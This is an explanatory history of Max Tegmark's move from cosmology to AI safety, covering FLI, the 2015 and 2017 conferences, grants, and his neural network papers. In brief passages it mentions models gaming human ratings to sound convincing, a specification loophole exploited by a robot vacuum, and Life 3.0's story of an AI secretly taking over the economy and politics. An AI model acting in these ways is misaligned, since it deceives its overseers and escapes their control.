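# Max Tegmark's move from cosmology into AI safety

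## From cosmology to concern about AI, up to 2014

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked for about 25 years mainly on cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole. In 2014 he cofounded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. He later turned his MIT research group to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules. He now campaigns against the development of superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at essentially all intellectual work. He came to AI as an outsider, and the people best placed to act on his concerns were machine learning researchers, who had their own methods and priorities.

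### Physics as data analysis

Tegmark was born in Stockholm in 1967. He earned degrees in economics and then physics, left Sweden in 1990 and finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 1994, according to MIT's biographical page *Max Tegmark*. After posts in Munich, Princeton and Philadelphia, he joined MIT in September 2004. Much of his early work dealt with how to handle the coming flood of cosmological data, which would be more than cosmologists could process.

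The cosmic microwave background is radiation left over from the hot early universe. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, in a pattern that depends on about a dozen numbers, including the density of matter and the universe's expansion rate. To estimate these numbers, a cosmologist can try many combinations of values and calculate how probable each makes the observed map. With n data points, each calculation requires inverting an n × n matrix, which takes computing time proportional to n³. In their 1996 paper *Karhunen-Loève Eigenvalue Problems in Cosmology*, Tegmark, Taylor and Heavens noted that an earlier brute-force analysis of COBE satellite data had used 4,038 data points, while a future satellite might deliver ten million. Each inversion would then take about 15 billion times as long.

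Their approach rests on a tool from statistics, the Fisher information matrix. If L is the probability of the data given parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, its entries are

Fᵢⱼ = ⟨∂²(−ln L) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ⟩,

the average curvature of −ln L at the true parameter values. Strong curvature means that the probability falls off quickly as one moves away from the truth, so the data pin the parameter down. No unbiased method can achieve a standard error on θᵢ below 1/√Fᵢᵢ when the other parameters are known, and the floor rises to √(F⁻¹)ᵢᵢ when the same data must supply those too. This floor tells an analyst how much any shortcut costs. One can replace the data with a much smaller set of weighted combinations, chosen to keep nearly all the information about the parameters, and compare the attainable error before and after. Tegmark and his coauthors extended an existing compression method of this kind to several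 parameters at once, and judged that with a preliminary round of compression it would probably come close to the best possible accuracy even on the very large maps.

Two years later, in *Cosmic Complementarity*, Eisenstein, Hu and Tegmark used the same matrix to forecast what could be learned by combining microwave background data with galaxy surveys. The microwave background alone cannot determine the expansion rate (the Hubble constant) and the matter density separately, because quite different pairs of values produce almost the same pattern. Before the first atoms formed, however, sound waves travelled a definite distance, the sound horizon, through the hot plasma. That distance left a mark in the microwave background and a fainter one in the way galaxies cluster. Microwave data give its true length, and a galaxy survey gives its length on the survey's own scale, where distances come from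 the speed at which galaxies recede. Comparing the two gives the Hubble constant, and from that the matter density.

Adding the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a large map of galaxies, to the MAP satellite's polarization data cut the forecast error on the Hubble constant from 23 to 2.9 kilometres per second per megaparsec. The gain depended on ordinary matter making up a fair share of all matter. With a share of only 1.4 percent, the combined error was still 12. Tegmark later worked with the Sloan team, and their study of galaxy clustering shared first prize in the magazine *Science*'s Breakthrough of the Year for 2003, according to Science Friday's *Max Tegmark*.

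*The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) bears more directly on minds and machines. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that the brain acts as a quantum computer, housed in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. A quantum computer needs superpositions, states that combine several alternatives at once, and contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. Tegmark calculated how quickly this would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have a million ions each in two places, about ten nanometres apart, and a single collision with any of them would reveal which side of the membrane it is on. If there are N ions and each undergoes Λ collisions per second, the superposition lasts about 1/(NΛ), or 10⁻²⁰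 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark estimated 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons and thoughts work on scales of roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so he concluded that the brain computes classically and that ordinary neural network simulations had nothing fundamentally wrong with them.

Defenders of the quantum view contested the numbers. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* revised the estimates and found decoherence times in line with what the theory needed. *Quantum Models of Mind* then identified a mistake about the temperature regime in Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski's criticism of Tegmark's calculation. The dispute centred on microtubules. For neuron firing, the margin is at least fifteen orders of magnitude, and Tegmark found that even a neuron with a single ion crossing its membrane would decohere in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

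### The mathematical universe

Other scientists came to know Tegmark for a far more speculative idea. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) starts by assuming that a physical reality exists completely independently of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to an alien or a future computer, so it could not use human words such as "particle", which he calls baggage. Without them, only abstract entities and the relations between them remain, which is what he means by a mathematical structure. His mathematical universe hypothesis holds that physical reality *is* such a structure, whereas most physicists would say that mathematics describes it. To the objection that these are different claims, he answers that two things with exactly the same structure are the same thing. He presented the hypothesis to a wide audience in January 2014 with the book *Our Mathematical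 Universe*, and he was still cataloguing structures in November 2026, in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language*.

The mathematician Edward Frenkel, reviewing the book in the *New York Times*, wrote that parts of it pretended to stay within science while offering "science fiction and mysticism". Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, thought the proposal was more empty than wrong, because nothing could test it. A philosophical analysis, *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), accepted Tegmark's starting assumption and his demand for a description free of subjective ingredients, but distinguished a world that instantiates a mathematical structure from a world that is one. Reviewers often liked the rest of the book. In *Physics Today*, Sullivan (2014) called it "sometimes delightful but often annoying" and praised its account of the early universe. When Tegmark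 began to speak publicly about AI that year, he was respected for his data analysis but also known, under the nickname "Mad Max", for ideas that many colleagues did not regard as science.

### Raising money for unfashionable questions

Tegmark also had experience funding research that public agencies avoided. In October 2005, at a Berkeley symposium honouring the physicist Charles Townes, he launched the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi, now written FQxI), which he led with Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Schwarzschild (2005), in *Foundational Questions Institute*, put its initial budget at about $6 million over four years. All of it came from the John Templeton Foundation, which promotes dialogue between science and religion. The institute became a legal entity in February 2006, and some accounts date its founding to that year.

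In *The Foundational Questions Institute*, a guest post on the blog of the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues, Aguirre (2006) gave two criteria for a grant. The research had to be foundational, with a bearing on the deep nature of reality, and unconventional, meaning that nobody else would fund it. Some physicists objected that the normal agencies would fund such work if it were worth doing. Aguirre disagreed, guessed that Einstein and Bohr would have too, and noted that critics were free not to apply. The other complaint was about the donor, a foundation whose money Carroll had once refused. Aguirre replied that outside experts reviewed the proposals, that he and Tegmark made the scientific decisions on the reviewers' advice, and that the foundation had no say over individual grants.

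The first round, worth $2 million, drew 172 proposals asking for $23 million, from institutions that included Caltech, Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge, according to Woit's sceptical post *The Templeton Foundation*. Physics Today's *Templeton Foundation awards grants for speculative physics* (2006) reported that 30 physicists shared $2.2 million. The institute has since awarded more than $29 million, according to FQxI's *About Us*. Academics apply for most money on offer, so the number of proposals is weak evidence of how many applicants already cared about the questions. But Tegmark had seen one willing donor and an ordinary review panel draw leading universities into a neglected field, nearly a decade before he raised money for AI safety.

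### Why he turned to AI

Tegmark has given several reasons for the move, most of them years afterwards. One is curiosity. He told *New Scientist*, in remarks that MIT News reproduced, that he naturally gravitated to "the biggest unsolved mystery that's sort of coming within range", by which he meant intelligence, human and artificial. In a podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, he traced this interest to his teens, when the two biggest questions he could think of were the universe outside and the one inside people's heads. His physics also gave him a reason to expect that machines could match human intelligence. He argued in the same interview that intelligence is a matter of processing information, and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon does the processing. This fits his 1999 calculation,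 because if the brain needs no exotic quantum effects, one supposed obstacle to building a machine that equals it disappears.

The other reason is moral. Tegmark said that twenty-five years of studying a universe that looks mostly lifeless had left him struck by how much humanity could still become and how easily it could destroy itself first. In high school he had volunteered for a Swedish group that campaigned for nuclear disarmament, and the last chapter of *Our Mathematical Universe* deals with the risk of human extinction. In a September 2014 paper, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) discussed a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, for a superintelligence designed to safeguard humanity and its values. He argued that from the perspective of a physicist, who sees everything as an arrangement of elementary particles, designing one might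 be even harder than it appears. The book and the paper are useful evidence of his concerns at the time because he wrote them before he had a movement to explain or defend.

Tegmark says a New Year's resolution led him to start the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He had spent a lot of time complaining that people did not take AI safety seriously, and he promised his wife that he would stop complaining about anything unless he put work into changing it. He dates the promise to 1 January 2015, but FLI already existed by then, so he misremembers at least the order of events.

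Tegmark recalls that in 2013 and 2014 many AI researchers thought human-level machines were too remote for their dangers to need study. He cites Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT colleague, for the view that human-level AI is 300 years away. He also remembers that around 2015 many researchers would have said no system could answer an indirectly worded question, such as one about the capital of the state east of "this mountain with the faces on it", without fundamental breakthroughs in logic-based AI. Wiblin, his interviewer, likewise remembered often hearing ten years earlier that truly intelligent machines would never exist. Both men took the risk seriously and felt that events had proved them right, so they may overstate how united the opposition was. At least one leading AI researcher, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, already shared Tegmark's concern. In 2014 he joined Tegmark and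 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek in writing an opinion piece prompted by the film *Transcendence*.

### Neural networks, and two ways to trust them

The systems at issue are mostly neural networks, which are large calculations made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the answer on. To train the network, a programmer feeds it examples and scores its output. The computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. Tegmark describes the weights as knobs, and training as finding the settings that give the best performance.

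A trained neural network is hard to understand because nobody writes down the procedure it follows. Unlike an ordinary program, whose steps and variables were chosen and named by a person, it consists of unlabeled numbers, 200 billion of them in an example Tegmark gave in 2022. One ability can depend on thousands of units scattered through the network, and an engineer can look up any weight and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

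A language model is a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It can write whole answers by predicting one fragment after another, and developers train it further to make those answers useful. Alignment means getting such a system, or any AI, to pursue what people intend. This is difficult because training improves a score that only stands in for the intention. If people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings, it may learn to sound convincing rather than to be correct. The worry grows as systems become more capable, because they can find more ways to raise the score that their makers did not foresee.

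Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious form of this research, they try to work out which computations produce a given behavior. For example, a researcher might look for the part of a language model that represents a city's location, alter it, and check whether the model's answers about that city change as predicted.

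Formal verification comes from a different tradition, mathematical proof. It starts with a formal specification, which states precisely what a system must or must not do, and then proves that the system meets it. Testing a sorting program on a million lists can miss the one that breaks it, while a proof covers every possible list. But a proof is only as good as the specification. If the specification requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Deciding what to specify is easy for sorting but very hard for a demand such as "do no harm".

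Tegmark wants to combine interpretability with proof. On his Future of Life Institute profile page, he writes that he will trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he can prove it, "since no matter how smart it is, it can't do the impossible". It is hard to prove much about a black-box network, so he told Wiblin that training one should be only the first stage. In the second, people would extract what the network has learned and put it into a safer system. The plan therefore depends on interpretability first working well enough to extract that knowledge.

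### What would count as uptake

Physicists could accept some of Tegmark's work and reject the rest. A cosmologist could measure distances with the sound horizon and apply to FQXi for a grant while thinking the mathematical universe hypothesis had no content. Machine learning researchers, meaning people in universities and companies who publish on or build learning systems, could be just as selective, so their response to him needs more than one measure.

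Conference attendance and signatures on open letters are the easiest evidence of Tegmark's influence to count, but also the weakest. A researcher may go to a conference to meet colleagues, or sign a letter because they broadly agree with it. Use of his group's results is stronger evidence, and includes papers that build on them, replications, software that others adopt, and funding and jobs devoted to the same line of work. But an engineer may use one of the group's techniques to make a network more accurate without thinking about safety. Agreement with Tegmark's proposals is separate, because someone can believe that developers should prove their systems safe, or should not build superintelligence at all, without having used any of his group's results. When researchers do use those results, part of the credit belongs to the students and colleagues who wrote the papers with him.

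## Founding the Future of Life Institute and gathering AI researchers, 2014 to 2017

### Five founders and a newspaper article

Tegmark founded FLI in March 2014, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. He had four cofounders. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, already funded groups that study threats to humanity's survival. Anthony Aguirre had run the Foundational Questions Institute with Tegmark since 2005. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, was at Boston University. None of the five was an established machine learning researcher, although Krakovna later became one at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory.

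The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at MIT in May 2014. The listed speakers included the geneticist Ting Wu and the physicist Frank Wilczek (Future of Life Institute, 2014). They discussed personal genetics as well as AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn had also cofounded. FLI's founders wanted to support research and initiatives "for safeguarding life", a mission broad enough to include nuclear weapons and biotechnology. They ran the institute as volunteers. Its large budget came years later, from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

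The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, claims some credit for FLI. CFAR published case studies of its own effect on existential risk, including a section on organizations in which its alumni had played a large role. That section covers FLI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. But CFAR was arguing for its own usefulness, and its alumni might have built the same institute without attending a workshop. FLI also recommended a $111,757 grant to CFAR in its first round of grants.

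In April 2014 the *Huffington Post* published an opinion piece by Tegmark, Hawking, Russell and Wilczek, which *The Independent* also ran. Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes a passage in which the four imagined a superior alien civilization sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly answer that it would leave the lights on, they wrote, yet that was more or less how it was treating AI. They complained that little serious research on the problem took place outside small nonprofits, and named four, including FLI, which was then about a month old. Among the writers, only Russell worked on AI; the others were physicists.

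### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI brought the two sides together from 2 to 5 January 2015, at a conference in San Juan called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tegmark issued the invitation with a scientific organizing committee. Nine of its eleven members worked in AI: the three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, and the professors Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Francesca Rossi and Murray Shanahan. A researcher who had never heard of FLI would have known several of these names. Tallinn, FLI and CSER paid for the meeting and helped organize it.

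The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 names under its group photograph. The machine learning researchers included Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google and later a cofounder of OpenAI. Tom Dietterich came as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. They met economists, lawyers, Elon Musk and the people who had worried about superintelligence longest, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

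The organizers ordered the programme carefully. After a morning of overview talks, the first long session was about jobs and economic growth. The next morning's speakers discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and the organizers asked them to leave machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" came only after that. It was about the idea that an AI that could improve itself might become far more capable than people in a short time. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shanahan and DeepMind's Shane Legg. The last session was about law. Every day but the last had more than two hours free after lunch for discussion on the beach.

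FLI kept journalists out so that people would speak candidly, whether they were worried about AI or contemptuous of those who were. It also applied the Chatham House Rule, which barred participants from passing on each other's remarks without permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI* adds that the meeting stayed secret until it was over. *Wired* soon reported on it in *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), which opened with Musk on stage and called his presence remarkable at a conference on AI ethics, a subject that had belonged to "obscure academics". The slides are public, but the arguments that followed them are not, so there is little evidence of who changed their mind.

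### A letter that researchers could sign

The conference produced an open letter and a longer document on research priorities. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, praises the field's progress, mentions the possible end of disease and poverty, and recommends more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It presents the idea as a continuation of a panel that AAAI convened in 2008 and 2009, with Horvitz and Selman as chairs. It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction" and, unlike FLI's 2023 letter, does not call for a pause.

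The priorities document has more in it to disagree with. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the version that appeared in AAAI's magazine, began with near-term subjects such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. They divided the computer science into four problems:

- *Verification:* proving that a system meets its formal specification.
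- *Validity:* making sure that a system which meets its specification does not still do something unwanted.
- *Security:* preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- *Control:* keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

They explained that a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof gives no protection if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ has a loophole, like the one that lets a sorting program return an empty list. Their own example of a loophole is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have required a clean floor. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake in general, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial"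 to check ψ against.

Learning systems are harder still to verify. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", but most hold only in simple settings, such as when every example is drawn independently from one fixed source. Even there, a useful guarantee can take an impractical number of examples. Systems that rewrite themselves face a further problem because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A program that reasons within such a system therefore has no straightforward way to prove that an equally powerful successor will reason correctly. Russell and his coauthors did not know whether anyone could overcome this. Tegmark was one of those coauthors, so he had acknowledged several of the main difficulties in 2015, before he argued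 for provably safe AI.

Russell and colleagues worded the long-term half of the document very cautiously. They argued that few researchers would confidently dismiss the chance of machines surpassing people at most cognitive tasks as negligible, but they did not predict that it would happen. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. On that reasoning, a modest investment in safety research makes sense for the same reason as home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They also quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, along with its view that more research would be valuable, and "vigorously" rejected some people's description of the agenda as anti-AI. The insurance argument supports the small research budget they were asking for, but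 it would not justify halting AI development, which would cost much more.

Almost anyone in the field could accept the letter's wording, and many people signed it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), published in AAAI's magazine, lists the earliest signatories in order. Russell came first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Rossi, who was then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, were eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth. None of the three is in the Puerto Rico photograph, so support for the letter went beyond the people FLI had hosted. Sutton spoke at the conference but is not on the magazine's list, though he may have signed later.

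The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by late 2015 and later passed 8,000. That total is a poor measure of opinion among machine learning researchers, because the signatories also included artists, filmmakers and health-care workers. The first few dozen names are better evidence, since they include the presidents of the field's two main societies and the research heads of large companies. When such people endorse work on AI safety, a young researcher can take it up with less fear of looking foolish. But the letter was broad enough that someone who cared only about buggy software in cars could sign it in good conscience. LeCun signed it and became one of the best-known critics of warnings about superintelligence, a position consistent with the letter.

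Journalists gave Tegmark a good deal of credit for the wider alarm, and Scientific American was too generous in describing Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk as all responding to his initiative. Hawking and Musk were also advisers to CSER by January 2015, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before.

### Musk's money and the first 37 projects

At the end of the Puerto Rico meeting, Musk announced a $10 million donation to FLI for research grants, according to FLI's *2015 a year in review*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that the public announcement followed on 15 January. Musk gave the signatures as his reason for donating. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed with them.

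Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that by the end of March FLI had received about 300 applications, asking for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals, and FLI named 37 winners on 1 July. It planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's donation on them and the remaining $4 million later, on whatever looked most promising. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) contributed another $1,186,000 to the awards. FLI put the total at about $7 million when it announced the awards, but its archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

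More than a fifth of the total, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy under Bostrom. The grant would make his Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). (Oxford closed the institute in 2024.) Most of the other grants were small. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported receiving $49,310, enough for a part-time researcher for about a year.

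The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes the projects, which varied widely. Heather Roff would study what "meaningful human control" of a weapon requires, Michael Webb would study how to tax an economy in which machines do most of the work, and Michael Wellman would study how trading algorithms might cause a financial crisis. Manuela Veloso, who builds mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon, wanted them to explain their choices to the people around them.

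Several teams wanted machines to learn what people value by watching them. The usual algorithms assume that people choose the best available means to their ends. Owain Evans proposed dropping this assumption because people procrastinate and act on impulse. With the assumption in place, an algorithm that watches someone put off work will conclude that the work does not matter to him. Russell's team made a similar point about limited ability. A machine should not infer that people do not care about curing cancer just because they have not managed to.

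Other grants went to research on proof. Alex Aiken proposed software that would generate programs for probabilistic reasoning, along with formal proofs that the programs obey the laws of probability. André Platzer had already used his verification tool, KeYmaera, on a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and wanted to reduce the labor that verification required. Ramana Kumar planned to build simple agents that reason about changing themselves, to test proposed ways around the Gödel problem. But FLI also funded Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who did not share Tegmark's preference for proof. He thought that proofs about self-modifying machines rest on such unrealistic assumptions that they end up "not proving much at all". He preferred to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supported.

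Few projects dealt with the neural networks that were then transforming the field. One was led by Fuxin Li, who wanted to know why changes too slight for a person to see can make a network misclassify an image, and how a network could estimate when to distrust its own answer. Open Philanthropy thought deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was somewhat under-represented, and suspected that the competition's terms were partly responsible. FLI had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, for reasons the funders never learned.

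### What the grants produced

Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had perhaps the most influential later career of the recipients. He proposed an AI system that would act as a human operator would have wanted, without the operator having to approve each step. In 2017, by then at OpenAI, he was first author of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared pairs of short clips of a system's behavior and picked the better one. The researchers trained a network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for training the system. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way. His coauthors included Legg, who had helped organize the Puerto Rico meeting, and Dario Amodei, who had sat on FLI's review panel and later cofounded the AI company Anthropic. FLI had identified the right people early, but it cannot take much credit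 for the paper, because Christiano was working on the problem before the grant and OpenAI and DeepMind employed him and his coauthors.

Katja Grace's AI Impacts went on to run large surveys of machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used support from the program for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning. The workshop is a better sign of uptake than a signature because it brought safety into one of the field's main conferences.

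The fullest assessment of the round is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published a year and a half into the projects. By then, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer, judged four of the projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy thought nine more were good enough that it might have funded them itself, and that they would probably not have happened without the round. It was less enthusiastic about the six policy and strategy projects, some of which would probably have gone ahead anyway. The same was true of eight grants to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and that already cared about AI risk.

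About eight of the 37 projects would have missed the cut-off without Open Philanthropy's money. Judging by their first-year reports, six seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's staff had grown more worried about applicants who describe their existing work as safety research and then carry on as before. The budgets may have been too small to change the direction of much research. Many projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost.

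The program may also have influenced public funders. An officer at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought the publicity might also have contributed to a program on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but had no evidence of a link.

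None of this comes from a neutral party. Open Philanthropy was assessing a round it had helped to pay for, Dewey had helped FLI run the competition and had written the priorities document with Russell and Tegmark, and FLI staff reviewed the assessment before publication. Open Philanthropy did state its doubts openly and had little confidence in its ratings of individual projects. Even on a cautious reading, the grants supported a few dozen papers, some by established researchers such as Dietterich who used FLI's money to take on a new question. Dietterich's project dealt with "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers never anticipated, and he contrasted it with the field's earlier work on uncertainties that designers could list in advance. These papers are direct evidence that researchers took up the research agenda in the letter, but not that they expected superintelligence.

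### Asilomar and *Life 3.0*

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), Tegmark wrote that the people working on beneficial AI now needed to extend into the social sciences. FLI had also begun to campaign for divestment from nuclear weapons, and planned to support United Nations efforts to curb arms races in nuclear and autonomous weapons. Its next big AI meeting took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. This time Tegmark and his colleagues wanted participants to agree on principles, a harder task than agreeing that more research would be useful.

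The organizers collected existing reports on the benefits and risks of AI and condensed them into a draft list. Participants commented on the draft before they arrived, and at Asilomar small groups rewrote individual principles. Everyone then voted on the results. FLI kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported.

Some of the 23 principles are about research culture and some about ethics, for example that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. The last five deal with the longer term and go beyond the 2015 letter. In them, the participants declared that AI systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be under strict safety and control measures, and that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Bengio, LeCun, Russell, Sutskever and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind were among those who signed,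 so leading machine learning researchers had now endorsed rules for superintelligence.

It is less clear what they had agreed to. One principle was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus. Researchers who expect superintelligence in ten years and those who expect it in three hundred can both accept that. Another was that highly autonomous systems should align with "human values", but it did not specify whose values, or who decides when they clash. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that people can agree on broad principles like these because they interpret them differently, and that such principles give little guidance when two of them conflict. The voting rule made the problem worse, since a 90 percent threshold tends to remove anything specific enough to object to. FLI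 had also chosen the voters, so the vote cannot show how widely machine learning researchers as a whole shared their view. The principles were not binding either. They called for competing developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but included no way to check whether they did.

Tegmark wrote far more plainly about superintelligence in *Life 3.0*, a book for general readers published in August 2017. The title refers to three stages of life. Bacteria get their bodies and behavior from evolution, people can redesign their behavior by learning, and a third kind of life could redesign its body as well. The book opens with a story in which a small team secretly builds a superhuman AI and uses it to take over the world's economy and then its politics. Tegmark then describes possible futures ranging from a benevolent machine ruler to human extinction, and asks readers which they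 would want. He splits the problem of alignment into three parts: getting a machine to learn people's goals, to adopt them, and to keep them as it becomes more intelligent. Russell, reviewing the book for *Nature*, thought it was far from the last word on the subject but a fascinating look at the hard thinking the subject demands. He had been Tegmark's ally since 2014 and held one of FLI's grants, so his review is weak evidence of how the rest of the field received the book.

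## Physics methods applied to small neural networks, 2016 to 2024

Between the Puerto Rico and Asilomar meetings, Tegmark began to publish research on neural networks. He and his collaborators, many of them students, mostly worked with small networks and with problems whose answers they already knew. They used the methods physicists apply to complicated systems, looking for symmetries, ignoring details that hardly affected the outcome, and writing down a simpler model of the rest. An explanation that works for a small network may not hold for the far larger ones behind chatbots. But other researchers could easily repeat the small experiments to check and dispute the group's findings.

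### Why a network can be small

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) starts with a network that must give the probability that a greyscale photograph shows a cat. With a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel, there are 256 to the power of a million possible photographs, and an arbitrary function would need a separate probability for each, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Yet networks with a few million weights, or even a few thousand, classify photographs quite well. Mathematicians had already proved that a network with one hidden layer (the units between input and output) can approximate any smooth function, but their theorems did not show that a network of practical size would be enough.

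Tegmark, the mathematician David Rolnick and Henry Lin, a physicist then at Harvard, argued that the functions people care about are a tiny and unusually simple minority of all possible functions. They worked with the negative logarithm of a probability, which corresponds to energy in statistical physics. In nature this energy is usually a polynomial of degree two to four. For a recording of 1,000 successive air pressures, a general polynomial of degree two has 501,501 coefficients. If each pressure directly affects only its neighbors in time, a property physicists call locality, all but about 2,000 of the coefficients are zero. If the same rule also holds at every moment, which is a symmetry, the coefficients repeat and only three are independent.

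To compute a polynomial, a network only has to add and multiply. Its units add anyway, and Lin and his coauthors showed that four of them can also multiply two numbers, u and v. Let s be the smooth nonlinear function that each unit applies. Close to zero,

s(x) ≈ s(0) + s′(0)x + s″(0)x²/2.

Give the four units the inputs u+v, −u−v, u−v and −u+v. Add the first two outputs and subtract the other two. The constant terms cancel, because two come with a plus sign and two with a minus. The linear terms cancel within each pair. The squares leave s″(0)[(u+v)² − (u−v)²], which equals 4s″(0)uv, so

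[s(u+v) + s(−u−v) − s(u−v) − s(−u+v)] / (4s″(0)) ≈ uv.

For example, the softplus function, s(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), has a second derivative of 1/4 at zero, so the denominator is 1. With u = 0.2 and v = 0.3, the first two outputs add up to 1.4482 and the other two to 1.3888. The difference is 0.0594, while the true product is 0.06. The relative error shrinks with the square of the inputs, so dividing u and v by ten first and multiplying the result by a hundred reduces it from about 1% to about 0.01%. Four units can therefore multiply to any desired accuracy, although training may never find the very large weights this requires. The derivation also requires a function that curves somewhere, so it does not cover ReLU, the popular choice at the time, which consists of two straight lines.

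Depth can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs to multiply many numbers. A deep network can multiply 32 numbers in five rounds by multiplying them in pairs, then doing the same with the products. This takes 31 gates of four units each, or 124 units. (The paper gives 160, though its own formula of four units per number yields 128.) Lin and his coauthors proved that a network with a single hidden layer would need 2³² units, more than four billion. The result applies to inputs that vary continuously. If every input is 0 or 1, one unit with a steep response is enough, because the product is 1 only when the inputs add up to 32.

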